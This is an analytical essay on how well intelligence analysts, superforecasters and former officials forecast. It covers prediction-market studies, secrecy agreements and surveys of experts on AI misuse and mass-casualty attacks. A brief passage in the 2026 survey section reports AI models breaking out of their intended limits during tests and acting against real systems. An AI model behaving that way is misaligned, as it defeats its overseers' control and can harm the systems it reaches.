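The analysts' market may have poorly reflected what intelligence agencies know, since agencies mostly express their judgments in written reports that specialists draft and colleagues review. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tested whether the market was more accurate than the reports. The result helps show whether the Good Judgment Project was compared with a weak benchmark. It can't show how outsiders would have done, because everyone on both sides had access to classified information.

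Researchers took 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014 and turned their predictions into 99 questions for a prediction market. If a report said that a country was "more at risk of widespread internal violence", for example, the question might ask whether two named groups would have a clash that killed at least 100 people before a certain date. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities that the wording implied.

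On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports were 42 points away. The market had more recent news, since its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports were published. But when the readers adjusted their estimates for later events, their average error fell only to 39 points. The market and the readers both overestimated the chance that events would happen. Of the predictions given a probability of around 70 percent, only eight of the readers' 24 and four of the market's 15 came true.

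Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the readers' estimates of what the reports implied partly reflected their own opinions. Each reader had given a personal forecast on the question just before reading the report, and a fresh opinion is hard to put aside, particularly when a long report contains no number. The correlation between the personal forecasts and the estimates was 0.52. The reports also looked more accurate when the reader was a more accurate forecaster. Across the five readers, the correlation between the average Brier scores of the personal forecasts and those of the estimates was 0.98.

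Mandel also calculated how the readers' own forecasts compared with the market's.

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Readers working alone did about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they scored slightly better than the market, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Mandel concluded that the study neither established nor ruled out an advantage for the market.

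Stastny and Lehner answered that some correlation is inevitable when two forecasts concern the same event. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast without bias, the two sets of numbers will still be strongly correlated, because both are higher in summer. To allow for this, they compared each reader's estimates of what the reports implied with the other readers' personal views. The average correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 with the reader's own views. From the difference, they estimated that personal opinion accounted for about 12 percent of the variation. They also argued that a report that says "fair chance" has no hidden correct number, and that its accuracy depends on what readers take it to mean.

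The reply deals well with the correlation of 0.52, but it doesn't explain why lone readers were as accurate as the market. That result casts doubt on whether the market won because it combined many opinions. The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Members of a public panel could likewise disagree about what a former official means by calling an attack "a real possibility".

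A finding by Stastny and Lehner suggests that the reports contained useful information beyond their predictions. In 37 cases, a reader's own forecast moved in the opposite direction from what the report seemed to imply, and 32 of those forecasts became more accurate. The readers had apparently learned from the report's account of causes while rejecting its conclusion. This is another reason to ask former officials to explain why plots fail, in addition to asking for a numerical estimate.

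### The Canadian record

The best evidence that official analysts can forecast well comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by a government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The unit's 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, so nobody had to guess what they meant. One edited example gives a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months.

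In 94 percent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074. Using the overall rate at which the predicted events happened as the forecast every time would have produced a worse score, 0.240. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

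The analysts were, if anything, too cautious. Events they considered likely happened even more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes applied the extremizing formula described earlier, with a set to 2.2, which reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The American reports in Stastny and Lehner's study erred in the opposite direction, so a researcher can't assume that all official forecasts need the same correction.

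Some of the Canadian analysts' accuracy may come from the choice of forecasts. Mandel and Barnes left out about 16 percent of the unconditional forecasts because words such as "could" were too vague for a number, and about 20 percent of the numerical ones because the outcome was unclear. The Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097 when they treated the vague forecasts as 50 percent, and to 0.090 when they instead gave the unclear outcomes partial scores. Both scores are still good. But the analysts also chose which predictions to make, and it is often easy to predict that two countries won't go to war in the next six months. Their score therefore does not show that they would have beaten the American market on its questions.

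There was also no group of outsiders answering the same questions. The Canadian record shows that people in an intelligence unit, with managers and colleagues checking their work, can produce accurate probabilities, but not how much the secret information contributed. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a later review of the research programme, again found high accuracy and too much caution. It also found that accuracy suffers substantially when readers interpret words like "likely" for themselves.

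### Why there is no newer test

A better experiment would be simple to design. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts using their usual methods. Researchers could add a group without clearances and combine each group's answers in the same way. Only the agencies can arrange the classified part, and Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that U.S. agencies do not systematically score their own estimates.

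The market that made Goldstein's comparison possible closed after its funding ended in 2020, when IARPA had failed to find another agency to run it permanently. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. Sixty percent gave answers involving bureaucratic politics, 56 percent mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 percent said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market.

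No newer public study appears to have compared forecasters with and without clearances on the same questions. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the intelligence agencies resume their work on crowd forecasting, beginning with a pilot programme at an outside research centre. Until such work resumes, the public evidence consists mainly of results on 139 questions from more than a decade ago.

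### Forecasters and specialists

Whether superforecasters also beat specialists, such as virologists, is a separate question, although people sometimes cite the 30 percent claim as evidence that they do. A person can have subject expertise without secret information, or the reverse. The Arb Research review found surprisingly few studies comparing superforecasters with specialists. In some, the specialists had a goal other than accurate forecasting, and in others there were too few of them to make a good group forecast.

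The best study in the review found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists, and it found that the forecasters had an advantage of about 3 percent. That study was an unpublished extension of *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, in which a crowd's probabilities for disease outbreaks closely matched how often the events occurred. The reviewers thought there was a 40 percent chance that specialist knowledge helps more in technical fields such as machine learning.

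Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a superforecaster in the original project, responded that the best results come from using both kinds of people. The evidence is compatible with that and gives no good reason to leave specialists off a panel on AI misuse.

### From missile tests to secret plots

The competition's questions covered events from a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). One question from 2014 was whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before 10 May. The organisers could score such a question only if they could find out what happened. Even the administrators of the classified market settled questions largely from news outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. The organisers of the public competition could not have asked whether the FBI would secretly stop a biological plot before 10 May, because nobody could have told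 the forecasters the answer.

The competition had to leave out events that never become public, which favours people without clearances. Classified files should give the largest advantage on those events. Events that end up in the news often leave public signs beforehand, such as troop movements or speeches.

An average score can also hide a large advantage on a few questions. Suppose secret files make no difference on 134 of 139 questions, where analysts average a Brier score of 0.15 and a well-organised crowd of outsiders averages 0.10. On the other five, the files show that an event is about to happen. The analysts give it a 90 percent chance and score 0.01, while the outsiders give it 20 percent and score 0.64. Overall, the analysts average 0.145 and the outsiders 0.119. The outsiders' average is about 18 percent better, even though they were badly wrong on all five questions where the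 secret information mattered.

People involved in the original work have acknowledged the limits of forecasting from public information. Jason Matheny, who helped start the project from the intelligence side, told NPR in 2014 that there were likely to be questions "for which open source information isn't likely to be enough". In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*, Hatch acknowledged that forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, such as when political decisions depend on classified data. According to the same article, forecasting cannot settle questions about the present, such as whether a country has a nuclear weapons programme. The number of plots the security services stopped last year is also an existing fact, so a person who has read the files doesn't need to forecast it.

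Estimates of AI misuse also involve much smaller probabilities, and a good record of forecasting elections and missile tests is weak evidence of skill at estimating those. Forecasters in the competition found out within months whether they had been right and could learn from their mistakes, but someone who estimates the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic may never get useful feedback.

Starting from past events, as the superforecasters do, also works less well here. The public list of North Korean missile launches was nearly complete, so an outsider could start from almost the same base rate as an analyst. But some past attempts at biological attack are secret, and even a forecaster skilled at adjusting base rates can't know how many cases are missing.

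## What can former officials bring out with them?

A former official might know how many past plots are missing from the public record but not be allowed to reveal the number. US officials who have seen classified information promise to keep it secret for life, and many must also show their writing to the government before they publish it. They can usually still share general lessons, such as why plots tend to fail. It is less clear whether they can share a probability estimate in a survey, because the estimate may reflect both general lessons and secret facts.

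### A promise for life

Before they see classified information, US officials sign Standard Form 312, promising to "never divulge classified information to anyone" without checking that the person has authorisation. Those who need the most closely held intelligence, called Sensitive Compartmented Information, also sign Form 4414. Appeals court judge Niemeyer notes in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021) that both forms apply during employment "and at all times thereafter". "Anyone" includes a researcher who runs a panel, so an official who tells her classified information in confidence breaks the agreement even if she never publishes it.

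Former officials also face prepublication review, in which an agency reads a text before it is published and removes anything classified or otherwise protected. Niemeyer describes rules that differ by agency.

| Agency | What former staff must submit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything for the public that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on subjects where the author had classified access | Usually reviewed within 30 days |
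| Defence Department | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department | Articles due 10 working days before publication, books 30 |
| National Security Agency | Anything the author is not sure complies with the agency's rules | Goal of 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Any publication that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | Goal of 30 days |

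Someone who once worked for the Director of National Intelligence would have to submit an article on AI and bioterrorism for review even if every fact in it came from a newspaper. Reviewers are allowed to read a wide range of material but remove only the protected parts, a process Niemeyer compares to a funnel.

### The court rulings

Frank Snepp, a former CIA agent, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for the prepublication review his agreement required. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. A Supreme Court majority ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had broken the agreement anyway and had to give the government his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

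The majority reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgment may reveal something the CIA would have recognised as harmful, because the agency knows more about what could expose a source. Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, replied that a book without secrets had not damaged the confidentiality the contract was supposed to protect. The majority's reasoning also applies to forecasts, since a former official may sincerely believe that an answer of 2 percent gives nothing away, without knowing what else has leaked since.

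In 2019, five former employees of national security agencies challenged the review rules in the table. They argued that the rules were vague and too broad and gave officials too much power to suppress speech. Niemeyer's court rejected the challenge in June 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Ratcliffe*. The committee had supported the former employees, arguing that the Snepp ruling did not settle the legality of today's much larger system. That system covers millions of current and former employees, according to the ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines*.

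Niemeyer also explained why agencies may cut facts that have already appeared in the press. When a journalist reports a secret, readers can't be sure it is true, but a former official appears to confirm it by repeating it. The same problem arises when former officials discuss events from after they left.

Four of the five plaintiffs had submitted books for review. They complained of needless cuts and, in some cases, long delays, although the court never tested their accounts at trial. Richard Immerman, who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, waited from January to July 2013 for a review of his history of the CIA. After he appealed, he could publish about 80 percent of what the agencies had first removed. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA employee, waited eleven months for one book. In an earlier dispute over *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government cut its demands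 from 339 deletions to 168 after negotiating with the author's lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

Authors who negotiate with the CIA can evidently recover a lot of text. But few people will negotiate over one answer in a survey that takes an afternoon. They are more likely to skip the question or give a number they could defend from public evidence.

### Could a percentage give away a secret?

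None of the rules that Niemeyer quotes mentions surveys, forecasts or probabilities, but their wording might still cover all three. The CIA's regulation applies to oral and electronic presentations as well as written ones, and its secrecy agreement extends to material that "might be based on" classified information. Form 4414 covers writing that the signer has reason to believe is "derived from" compartmented intelligence. If a former analyst would have answered 0.1 percent from public sources but answers 1 percent because of classified files, the difference is arguably derived from those files.

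There is also a reasonable argument that the rules don't apply, because the panel member publishes nothing and the researcher publishes only a median that mentions no agency, source or plot. A cautious panel member would still ask their former agency before taking part. If the agency wanted to see every answer, a three-round Delphi study might need three reviews.

How much a former official's forecast reveals about classified information depends on the question. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the security services secretly stopped several biological plots last year. A survey asks former officials for the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic. If they knew about such plots, 60 percent of them would answer above 1 percent, and if there were no plots, 20 percent would. After seeing one answer above 1 percent, the reader should raise the chance that the plots existed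 to (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 25 percent. The answer is only a hint, because the official might just think that viruses are easy to make.

The survey's organizers might instead ask officials directly whether the services stopped several plots last year. If 95 percent of officials would say yes when the services had stopped them and 1 percent would say yes when they had not, one "yes" would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that they had from 10 percent to 91 percent. The official would have practically disclosed the secret, even if the answer took the form of a probability.

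The same calculation shows why researchers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing safer questions. An answer helps to estimate the attempt rate only if it would have been different had the secrets been different, and that difference also lets a reader infer the secret. Narrow questions about one country, year and weapon are the most useful and the most revealing. Anonymity helps, because readers can't treat a number as official confirmation if they don't know who gave it. But the researchers usually see the individual answers, and the official has promised not to disclose secrets to them either.

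### What a former official can say openly

Former officials can share general knowledge much more easily than the details of specific cases. A former official can't describe how an informant exposed a particular cell, but can usually say that plotters often get caught because they talk too much. Someone who has worked in several agencies can also explain which reports tend to reach Washington and which stay with the local police. An estimator could use both when deciding how far to trust a public database of plots.

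Panjabi (2026) gives an example in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, which Fortune published on 9 October. He recalls that in 2023 the White House Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi advised him to wait, because officials had agreed beforehand that sustained transmission between people would be the sign of an emergency. Health officials helped his team compare data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years, and the number of cases was not unexpectedly high.

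Panjabi wants governments to prepare for AI in the same way, by choosing warning signs in advance and deciding what to do if each one appears. One sign would be somebody without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgment. Another would be an order to a DNA company for a dangerous sequence designed by AI. A third would be proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

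Most of Panjabi's evidence is public. He cites a warning by Bill Gates, a voluntary safety accord that AI companies had signed at the White House that week, and a Senate bill on screening DNA orders that had not advanced since January. He also cites Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which people misused its models for biology. One involved a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Panjabi's description doesn't show that this person wanted to hurt anyone, so an estimator shouldn't count the case as an attempted attack.

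He draws on his former job for the Situation Room story and for the observation that, in almost every crisis he worked on, the decisive moment came before people agreed there was a crisis. Readers have to take his word for both. He doesn't give a probability of an attack or a number of foiled plots. He writes that AI has not yet removed the physical barriers to making a virus because it still takes DNA, equipment and a laboratory, an argument any biologist could make. The article is useful for deciding what to ask a panel, but it contains almost no information about the attempt rate.

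### Old knowledge and willing speakers

Panjabi's inside story is three years old, and everything he cites about AI in 2026 is public. Most former officials are in the same position, because their access normally ends when they leave. An old rate can quickly become misleading, as in the earlier example of chemical terrorism, where the number of attacks fell sharply after 2016.

AI will make some of what former officials know go out of date faster than the rest. An official who left in 2021 read about plotters who had no capable chatbot to consult. Even if most of them failed because they lacked laboratory skills, that may not be true of plotters in 2028. Her understanding of why people join violent groups will probably stay accurate for longer. A panel organiser should therefore ask when each member last had access, and give older experience less weight on questions about capability than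 on questions about motive.

The former officials who speak publicly are also not typical of the whole group. Timothy Edgar, the first plaintiff in the 2019 case, said the review rules had dissuaded him from writing some pieces. Mark Fallon, another plaintiff, said he had turned down offers to write opinion articles because of possible delays and objections. Others may keep quiet because they have nothing alarming to report. If 20 of 100 former officials are alarmed about biological attacks, and half of the alarmed ones speak out but only 5 percent of the others do, then 10 of the 14 speakers are alarmed. That is 71 percent, compared with 20 percent of the whole group. Researchers can reduce this bias by inviting people who have never written on the subject, although some will decline.

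Some people may also enjoy hinting at what they know. *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* (2026) examined a Swedish web forum where users had spent more than 16 years discussing the location of a secret government bunker. A small core of users controlled much of the discussion, and hints at private knowledge helped maintain the hierarchy. Forum users are a poor stand-in for retired intelligence officers, so this is weak evidence about panels, but it is still a reason not to treat a knowing remark in a survey comment as fact.

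### Ten officials who read the same report

Former colleagues may agree with each other because they all relied on the same source, as happened before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies said in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

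The claim about biological weapons is the closest to AI misuse. According to the commission, it rested almost entirely on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who said that Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed on what he said, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on it. An official who read several of these reports might have thought the evidence was growing, even though most of it came from Curveball, who was lying.

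If someone had surveyed ten cleared officials in late 2002, most would probably have given a high probability that Iraq had biological weapons. Their agreement would have been weak evidence because their errors were correlated. When *n* people's errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) people with independent errors. Ten people with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2, independent people. Even at a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to fewer than four.

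Extremizing the group's forecast, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1, would have made the error worse. With *a* set to 2, the formula from the last section turns 90 percent into almost 99 percent, but the added confidence is unjustified if all ten people got their 90 percent from Curveball.

Analysts who read the same reports can reach different conclusions. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme, and the Energy Department, which employed experts on uranium enrichment, doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. Technical knowledge helped the Energy Department interpret the evidence better, which is a reason to put specialists on a panel with former officials. But the State Department's analysts agreed with the other agencies that Iraq had biological weapons. Many people outside the US government also believed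 this, so a panel without clearances might have been wrong too.

A researcher can't ask former officials which reports they read, but she can usually ask where and when they worked, and use the answers to avoid filling a panel with people from one office. Five people who served in the same counterterrorism unit in the same years may contribute little more than one of them would.

### Trusting a secret because it is secret

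Outsiders can't check a reason that an official isn't allowed to give. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* points out that when agencies restrict access to their reports based on public information, fewer people can find the mistakes. The problem is worse when the evidence is classified and the argument exists only in a panel member's memory.

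People who can't check a claim may treat its secrecy as a sign of quality. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In the first, participants made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave more weight to information when it was secret. In the second, they read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers randomly chose which paper to describe as previously classified. Their New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, reports that most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

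The third experiment used a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan, written by members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. Some participants were told that the memo had been secret, and others that it had always been public. The first group rated it more useful and accurate. They also thought the council's decisions based on it were wiser, so the label also affected their view of the people who had used the information.

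The effect was not large. In the second experiment, participants gave secret information an average quality rating of 7.46 and public information 6.93, on a scale from 1 to 11 (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). A commenter who signed as Dick Heuer objected that nobody had shown that trusting secret information more is a mistake, since a classified report may well be more accurate than a newspaper article. Kristan Wheaton replied that participants had judged the same information differently depending on the label.

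The experiments show that the label changes people's judgment, but a reader who can't verify a document might sensibly treat the label as a clue about where it came from. The danger is giving that clue too much weight. Survey readers are especially at risk, because a number from "a former intelligence official" comes with a label but no document.

Former officials may give classified evidence too much weight. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023) reports that US intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified to open information, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. A former official with this habit might rely on a few memorable secret reports and neglect a large public study of laboratory success. One safeguard is to ask panel members for an estimate based only on public evidence before asking for their overall judgment, although the gap between the two answers could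 reveal something about the classified evidence.

### Private studies and conversations

Open estimates already contain information that readers can't see, and much of it has nothing to do with governments. In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a science or engineering graduate would be to obtain the DNA needed for a dangerous influenza virus. The median specialist answered 10 percent, assuming the law did not require companies to screen orders. Righetti reports that a large cluster gave much higher answers, and some of them cited private studies in which testers had tried to get past the screening.

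The median gave these people no extra weight, but Righetti treated the survey as a lower bound and used a higher figure in his model. He did so partly because the question covered all graduates rather than the few who could succeed in the laboratory. The written explanations showed that some high answers were based on evidence, though readers could not examine it.

Conversations can have an even larger influence, as with the private talks behind Righetti's estimate of how often a release becomes an epidemic. Serving officials sometimes contribute in this way too. For *Anonymous answers*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed experts on AI and biological risk, including policymakers in national governments, and withheld their names so that they would speak candidly. It published the answers about a year after the interviews and warned that some of the experts might have changed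 their minds.

Private evidence of this kind is easier to check than classified evidence. A company that commissioned a study of DNA screening can show it to a few trusted reviewers, and Righetti offered to share more of his reasoning with some decision-makers. A former official would need the government's permission to share a classified file, and the decision-maker would have to hold a clearance and have a need to know.

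## What have surveys of security officials and practitioners found?

Survey organisers can protect former officials by publishing only totals, but readers then can't tell which answers came from people who had seen classified files. The three main surveys of security experts on mass-casualty attacks, from 2005, 2015 and 2026, all have this problem, because no published results from any of them compare respondents who had access to classified information with those who did not.

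### Who answered in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology published the newest survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, in September 2026. Two of its four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, supported the project.

The organisers sent 350 invitations, first through their professional networks and later also to people whom participants suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people (32 percent) completed the questionnaire, which took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. Sixteen of them answered in an interview, where people may give more respectable answers than they would in private.

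The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that its sample probably has too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. Ninety-three percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. In the foreword, a retired general and the institute's chief executive write that they chose the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction. But a larger sample mainly reduces the effect of chance, and it won't correct the skew if most of the invitations go to people who worry about AI.

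The shares given earlier, 21 percent for the intelligence agencies (about 20 people) and 6 percent for the FBI (about six people), exclude respondents who had never served in government.

### What the practitioners thought about misuse

Every respondent ranked their top three AI threats to US national security. Seventy-two percent included "adversarial misuse" (the questionnaire's examples were AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons), and 51 percent included automated disinformation, the second most common choice.

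A ranking doesn't show how likely respondents think an attack is. Two people could both rank misuse first even if one put the chance at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 1,000. "Adversarial misuse" also covers both hostile states and individuals acting alone, whose attempt rates are largely unrelated. The institute listed the options in the same order for everyone, which may have favoured the options near the top.

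Twenty-five people, most of them specialists, answered an optional section on biological and chemical weapons. Thirteen (52 percent) thought AI would help attackers more than defenders, three thought the opposite, six expected a rough balance and three were unsure. A third of those who answered another question said AI already "meaningfully" increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon. Another 37 percent expected this within two or three years, and 12 percent thought it unlikely ever to happen. "Meaningfully" has no threshold, so some people may have meant a small increase and others a tenfold one.

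Only 25 people answered, so each answer counts for four percentage points. Even if the institute had chosen them at random, a result of 52 percent would be compatible with anything from about 34 to 70 percent among specialists in general.

The written comments are more useful to an estimator than the percentages. Respondents broadly agreed that AI can design pathogens, but disagreed about how much this matters. One wrote that design was "not nearly as important" as the ability to grow, store and spread a pathogen. Respondents also disagreed about whether the main danger comes from small groups or state programmes, and Righetti's model covers only small groups.

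Of the 42 people who answered the section on cybersecurity, 57 percent expected AI to shift the balance toward attackers. Respondents were most worried about AI that finds software flaws and turns them into working attacks, which 52 percent rated a critical risk and another 38 percent a high one. Sixty-eight percent put the lower barrier for less skilled attackers among their top three challenges. Yet 88 percent also expected AI to significantly improve or transform cyber defence. These views are consistent, since defenders may improve a great deal and still fall behind attackers.

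These answers may already be out of date. The survey closed on 15 July, and within weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed security incidents that occurred during tests of AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, in several incidents that summer a model broke out of its intended limits and acted against real computer systems.

The section on nuclear weapons, which also had 42 respondents, covered the use of AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The respondents mostly feared that a mistaken AI warning would lead to an accidental war. The results don't include a probability that terrorists will obtain a nuclear bomb or use a radiological one.

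The institute asked all respondents for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six percent put it at 10 percent or more, and 40 percent put it at 5 percent or more. The question covered deaths from an engineered pandemic as well as deaths caused by an AI system that escaped human control, so the answers don't show how much of the risk respondents attributed to misuse.

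The survey's median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the interquartile range ran from 15 to 75 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's website misreports this probability as a share of people, stating that 33 percent of respondents expected this to happen.

### Results that nobody has split by background

The Institute for Security and Technology asked respondents about their government service, agencies and fields, but it published no results comparing current with former officials or comparing respondents by agency or field. It wrote only that views on the opportunities AI offers split along professional backgrounds, and it gave no figures. It also did not report how many respondents held clearances.

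The published totals therefore don't show whether the 20 or so people from intelligence agencies were more or less worried about misuse than the other respondents, such as academics. They also don't separate serving officials, who may have read a report last month, from people who left ten years ago.

Publishing intelligence veterans' answers separately would help only if they differed greatly from everyone else's. With 20 veterans and 91 other respondents, a gap of less than about 24 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. Separate results for the biological section would be even less informative, because only four or five intelligence veterans answered it if they were as common there as in the whole sample. Publishing results for so small a group might also reveal who they were.

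The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields by 2032, which the institute notes is close to public forecasts. The institute suggests that different groups have noticed the same leap in capability. But the practitioners may have read the public forecasts, in which case the agreement is not independent support. The agreement also doesn't indicate that they drew on secret information.

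### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and weapons of mass destruction. Eighty-five replied, including R. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, Bobby Ray Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency, and academics, journalists and experts from other countries. Lugar explained in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) that he did not survey officials serving in the administration, partly because some of the questions were provocative. The survey therefore left out the people with the most recent classified access, except for a few who replied before taking government jobs.

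| Type of attack | Within five years: median (average) | Within ten years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Most of the averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Nine people put the chance of a nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent or more, and six put it at or near zero.

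Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of some attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70 percent over ten. He did not explain how he got these figures, and he warned that compounding the four answers could not alone give the combined risk, because the risks are not independent. But compounding the medians as if they were independent gives 48 and 67 percent, which suggests that he rounded his figures from these results.

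### What happened after 2005

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and concluded that the experts were poor at prediction. None of the attacks in the table had happened by the time of the review.

Their calculations show that this is hard to establish for any one kind of attack. They used the average five-year answers as attack rates and calculated the chance of three attack-free periods in a row as 61 percent for nuclear attacks, 53 percent for biological, 55 percent for chemical and 44 percent for radiological. The absence of an attack is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave one roughly an even chance.

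The absence of all four kinds is stronger evidence. Multiplying those chances gives about 8 percent, so the experts were probably too pessimistic as a group. The true probability would be higher if the risks rise and fall together, as they might when one terrorist organisation pursues several weapons. The calculation also assumes that the rates for 2005 to 2010 continued until 2020, which nobody in the survey forecast.

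The experts may also have been right that people would attempt attacks. If the police secretly stopped an attempt, it would not appear in the record of attacks. A former intelligence chief who gave a high estimate because they knew of real plots would then look like a bad forecaster.

The median expert in the survey also expected two new countries to get nuclear weapons within five years and four within ten. Only North Korea did, with its first test in October 2006. Of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question, 60 expected between two and five new nuclear states, and eight expected fewer than two. Access to secrets might have helped with this question, because intelligence agencies watch foreign weapons programmes closely. But Lugar published no results by background, so it is impossible to say whether the former intelligence officials were among the eight.

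### Faults in the wording and the sample

Booker and colleagues found that much of the survey's wording was too vague. The questions on biological and chemical weapons asked about a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities" but defined neither term, so one respondent might have had ten deaths in mind and another thousands. This makes it hard to judge whether such an attack later occurred, as well as what respondents were predicting. Terrorists carried out many small chemical attacks in the following decade, as the incident database described earlier shows. In August 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments held the Syrian government responsible, so it doesn't count as a terrorist attack, although it is probably the kind of event some respondents had feared.

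Many people appear to have answered exactly 50 percent. Across the eight questions about attacks, about 12 percent of the answers were in the fifties, compared with about 4 percent each in the forties and the sixties. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. If 10 of 80 people write 50 for that reason when their real guess would be 5, the average rises by almost 6 percentage points.

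The format also made it hard to see small risks. Lugar's charts put every answer above zero and below 10 percent in one bar, so a 1-in-11 chance looks the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance. Most of the argument over estimates of AI misuse is about numbers in that range. Booker and colleagues recommend offering a scale suited to very small numbers when experts think in those terms. They also recommend asking each expert for a low and a high estimate along with the best guess.

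Lugar and his staff chose the experts from people they knew. They tried to recruit from both the political left and right, but the answers can't represent the whole field. Lugar said the survey was not a scientific poll and that he hoped to encourage discussion of how to stop the spread of weapons.

Most respondents also answered questions outside their own fields. They could skip questions, but almost everyone answered nearly all of them, on topics from the black market in nuclear material to biological terrorism. Booker and colleagues conclude that many of the answers are not expert answers. They recommend giving each person only the questions that match their expertise, as the Institute for Security and Technology later did with its optional sections. This improves the quality of the answers but leaves very few respondents for each set of questions.

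In an analysis reconstructed from the charts, Booker and colleagues found that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in the answers. The rest presumably came from differences among the experts. They suggest comparing policymakers with scholars to find out whether one group was more pessimistic. They could not obtain the individual answers, which still exist in an archive. Somebody with access could compare the former intelligence officials with the rest and publish only group medians, which would keep Lugar's promise not to attribute individual answers.

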